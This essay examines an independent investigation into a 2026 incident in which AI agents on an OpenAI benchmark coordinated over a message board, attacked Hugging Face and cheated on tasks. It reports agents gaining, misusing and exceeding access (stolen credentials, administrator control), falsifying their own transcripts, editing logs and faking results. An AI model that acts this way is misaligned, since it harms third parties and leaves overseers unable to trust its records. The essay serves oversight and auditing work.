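### How the choice of transcripts changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a copy of all 1.2 million entries on the main board, most of which were fragments of files. The copy arrived late on the last day of the visit.

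OpenAI had found these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the flaws the agents had exploited. That was a sensible way to reconstruct the break-in but less suitable for studying how the agents cooperated, because an agent that spent three days organising other agents' attempts to cheat might never have mentioned Hugging Face.

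On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of records. They said they could also continue with the existing set if their report described what might be missing, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the rest would take much longer. The investigators then measured the gap by picking out 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and looking for the agent that had written each one. They found the author of only three among the 285 transcripts, although a more detailed search by OpenAI later found six.

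Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. With three traced, the 95% confidence interval for the share of messages whose authors were in the set is about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25%, which narrows the interval to about 20–30%. Because the search missed some authors, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%, which means the investigators had been working with less than a third of the relevant activity.

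OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple text search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. An outsider can understand this rule and work out what it would miss, such as an agent that communicated only through another channel. Combined with the original 285, these gave the investigators about 1,300 different transcripts, which implies that the simpler search did not return about 100 of the originals.

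The wider set changed the account considerably. A recurring word on the board was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others, though it had seemed to name a project phase. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The investigators could now see who had written and read most messages, so they could follow the large joint projects from start to finish. They also learned that agents had altered some entries in their own transcripts. A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have missed much of this even if it had quoted every one of them accurately.

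### Tracing 100 messages

To test whether the final set was complete, the investigators went from events to records. They drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. The appendix gives these counts:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that sent the message | 93 |
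| Found the likely author, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a system reset had erased that part of its activity | 2 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that sent the message, but not when it did so | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

These rows add up to 101. The accompanying text gives six messages between the first row and the last instead of seven, which would make the total correct. One of the three messages in the second row also came from an automatic script, so the table may include it twice.

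From this test, the report estimates that agents in the dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but that the dataset captured only "a bit over 90%" of that activity. The first figure includes the 99 out of 100 messages with a known or likely author, while the second includes only the 93 for which the investigators found the action itself. If an agent worked for ten hours and its transcript covered nine, all ten hours would count towards the first figure but only nine towards the second.

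A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both. The usual lower bound is the smallest true share p that would still have a 5% chance of producing a result at least this good. For 99 successes, it solves:

p^100 + 100 × p^99 × (1 − p) = 0.05

The answer is 95.3%. The same calculation for 93 successes gives 87.3%. The sample therefore supports "over 95%" for the first figure, but "well over 95%" holds only if the true rate is close to the estimated 99%. The true share of activity captured could plausibly be a little below 90%.

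The missing activity also wasn't spread evenly, so a dataset that contains 93% of all actions may contain far less than 93% of one important kind. Many transcripts ended early, and an agent submits its answer at the end of its run. The investigators therefore learned less about which cheats agents finally used than about how they developed them.

The test also covers only the main board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the package store. That was consistent with what the investigators saw, but they didn't check it carefully. If the 93% figure holds, the dataset would include the actions behind at least 88% of that communication (0.95 × 0.93). Neither figure includes the information that agents exchanged through outside services.

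Finally, the sample could not include any messages that agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that ran the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and they knew of no strong reason for agents to want messages deleted. However, they had no transcripts from the days when the agents had the most control.

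### Transcripts altered by the agents

The agents successfully falsified records of commands or their results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. They did this to deceive the benchmark's scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include that check.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They argue that they would probably have seen some intermediate cases if agents had gone much further, but they can't rule out that some did. The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96, since the search missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had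 founded the board.

OpenAI attested that it had supplied the transcripts unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that it had removed anything. But if an agent falsifies an entry as the system records it, the company can hand over the log unaltered and still supply false evidence. A hash chain can't reveal this kind of falsification.

The agents' reasoning was a useful check because they showed little sign of trying to falsify it. When a test worked, an agent often remarked in its chain of thought that the result was not the real one. This check would fail with a model that had learned to keep such remarks out of its reasoning. Records from systems the agent doesn't control, such as the package store's copy of a message or the target server's log of a connection, would be safer to rely on.

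An auditor can also narrow down which parts of a transcript the falsification puts in doubt. Once an agent has prepared to alter its record, the auditor should treat each later command as unconfirmed until another record supports it. Earlier commands remain as reliable as they were.

Keeping the main log out of the agents' reach worked during the period under investigation. Agents often edited or deleted log files they could reach, but these changes didn't affect the transcripts the investigators used, which OpenAI had recorded by another mechanism. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

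#### Reconstructing the order of events

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated when the actions in between took place.

They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which broadly agreed with the estimates. But known times tend to cluster, so the test included few of the long gaps where errors are largest. The worst error was about nine hours. The method is accurate enough to show that the attack grew on 11 July,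 but it can't always establish which of two agents made a discovery first.

### AI agents as readers of logs

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 32 years of full-time work to read at normal speed. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript.

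In a typical search, Sol went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote a summary. The investigators ran 12 such searches on the final set and checked what they could by hand. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly.

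One AI reader overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which emerged only in follow-up work on the third visit.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action.

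Sol had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they acknowledge that their method would not have been reliable with a reader that was trying to mislead them. Reading about agents that helped one another might have encouraged Sol to do the same.

Some findings depend on Sol more than others. The number of agents on the board comes largely from a text search, which anyone with the transcripts could repeat without an AI reader. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide their actions from people depends much more on Sol's judgment, and a reader sympathetic to the agents would tend to undercount such attempts. The finding that agents hardly ever considered alerting a human is somewhere in between. The search returned only ten cases, so the investigators could check them and discard the false ones, leaving three to six, but they couldn't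 check every case Sol might have missed.

An auditor can estimate how many altered transcripts an AI reader misses by running a second, independent reader. Suppose the first reader finds 96 altered transcripts and the second finds 80, with 64 on both lists. The second reader has found two-thirds of the first reader's 96. If it also found two-thirds of those the first reader missed, its 80 are two-thirds of the total, which is then about 120. Together the readers found 112, so both would have missed about eight.

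This estimate will be too low if both readers overlook the same kind of case, as two copies of Sol probably would. It is better to use a model from another developer, or people reading a random selection of transcripts. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the investigators could have used Anthropic's Claude or a model with public weights, and another noted that the report didn't make this clear. An auditor should settle in the contract which models it may use, because the choice of reader affects how far anyone can trust the results. The auditor could also plant some transcripts with known violations and count how many the reader finds.

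The investigators think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time they had without AI readers. Their judgment seems right for the broad history of the incident. But when a claim depends on a few passages, such as a claim that an agent knew it was deceiving someone, a person should read those passages in context before the claim goes into a report.

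### What the report could publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." As with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, readers have to rely on the investigators' view of what was important.

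Some redactions make the evidence harder to check. For example, the investigators first calculated that system resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, then lowered the figure to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the method for estimating how long each reset lasted and the reasons for the lower figure. The lower figure fits the message-tracing test, but readers can't repeat the calculation.

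The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They marked the paraphrases and the words they were unsure of, but many of the original passages were terse and ambiguous, which makes a paraphrase weak evidence of intent.

The investigators could open the transcripts only on site, but they wrote much of the report after leaving. They describe one agent that seemed to agree to sacrifice its own task for the others, but they couldn't confirm that it went through with the plan. A day of access after the first full draft to check quotations and anecdotes would have resolved some of these doubts.

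OpenAI commented on several drafts of the outside report, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before the two came out on the same day, and their agreement didn't cover checking that report's claims. The outside report therefore isn't confirmation of OpenAI's.

### Were the terms too narrow?

Several LessWrong commenters thought the inquiry was too restricted to count as independent. One objected that the team was too small, could examine only about a week of a much longer series of events, and had no access to the model behind most of the attack. Another argued that OpenAI's power to redact the report and refuse future access gave it broad control over the contents. The same commenter praised the investigators' work but wanted laws to require independent investigations of serious incidents. A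 third said the investigators should have withdrawn if OpenAI wouldn't let them examine how the agents' cooperation began.

A reply in the thread pointed out that the causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope. That explains the omission, but it doesn't answer the objection that the investigators should have refused that scope. Wijk and colleagues give a fuller defence in the report, saying that they stand by their main claims, that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when asked, and that bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating sets a strong precedent.

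The history of the datasets partly supports this defence. If the investigators had withdrawn after the first visit, they would not have measured the gap in the transcripts or received the wider dataset, and they learned about the falsified entries only from later work. But although OpenAI provided more evidence, it did not broaden the questions under investigation. The final report is therefore fairly strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but much weaker evidence about why they were disposed to do it.

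METR had asked for more than this the day before the agreement. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports, it wanted AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The proposal can be compared with what the investigators received:

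| METR's proposal of July 2026 | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model |
| Analyse training data | No study of how the behaviour arose in training |
| Ask whether the incident was part of a pattern | Outside the seven questions |
| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Outside the seven questions |

Access to the main model would have helped most with the last of these questions, and with the one OpenAI added about the benchmark. The investigators could have given the model only solvable tasks, or told it how to report a problem to a person, and seen whether it still joined an attack. Transcripts show what agents did in one set of circumstances, but seldom which circumstance caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone doesn't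 establish that a model is misaligned, because closer study has often found a benign explanation. The agents frequently wrote that the attack was outside their task, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, but doesn't show whether the impossible tasks, the other agents' encouragement or the model's training mattered most.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to cut off access to the model after the incident, but it could still have let the investigators send it prompts on an isolated machine without giving them the weights. If the company deletes or permanently disables a model, nobody can run these experiments later, so a contract's ban on deleting records should cover the weights of any model under investigation.

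Outsiders later examined the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which the inquiry had left out. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. These findings apply to the system at the time of the test and do not show whether it would have caught the July attack.

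Anthropic's own incidents show how much an outside inquiry can depend on the company's first search. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the company found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and discovered the fourth, which had happened in January, only in August.

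Incidents this rare would probably not turn up in a random sample, so an outside investigator needs to see the company's search rules as well as the transcripts those rules return. The investigator also needs to be able to run different searches. Someone who received only the records of the three incidents disclosed in July would have had no reason to look at January.

As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of posts included reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but no inquiry into these incidents. The list omitted the Hugging Face report, which METR had published in August, so an inquiry could exist without being listed.
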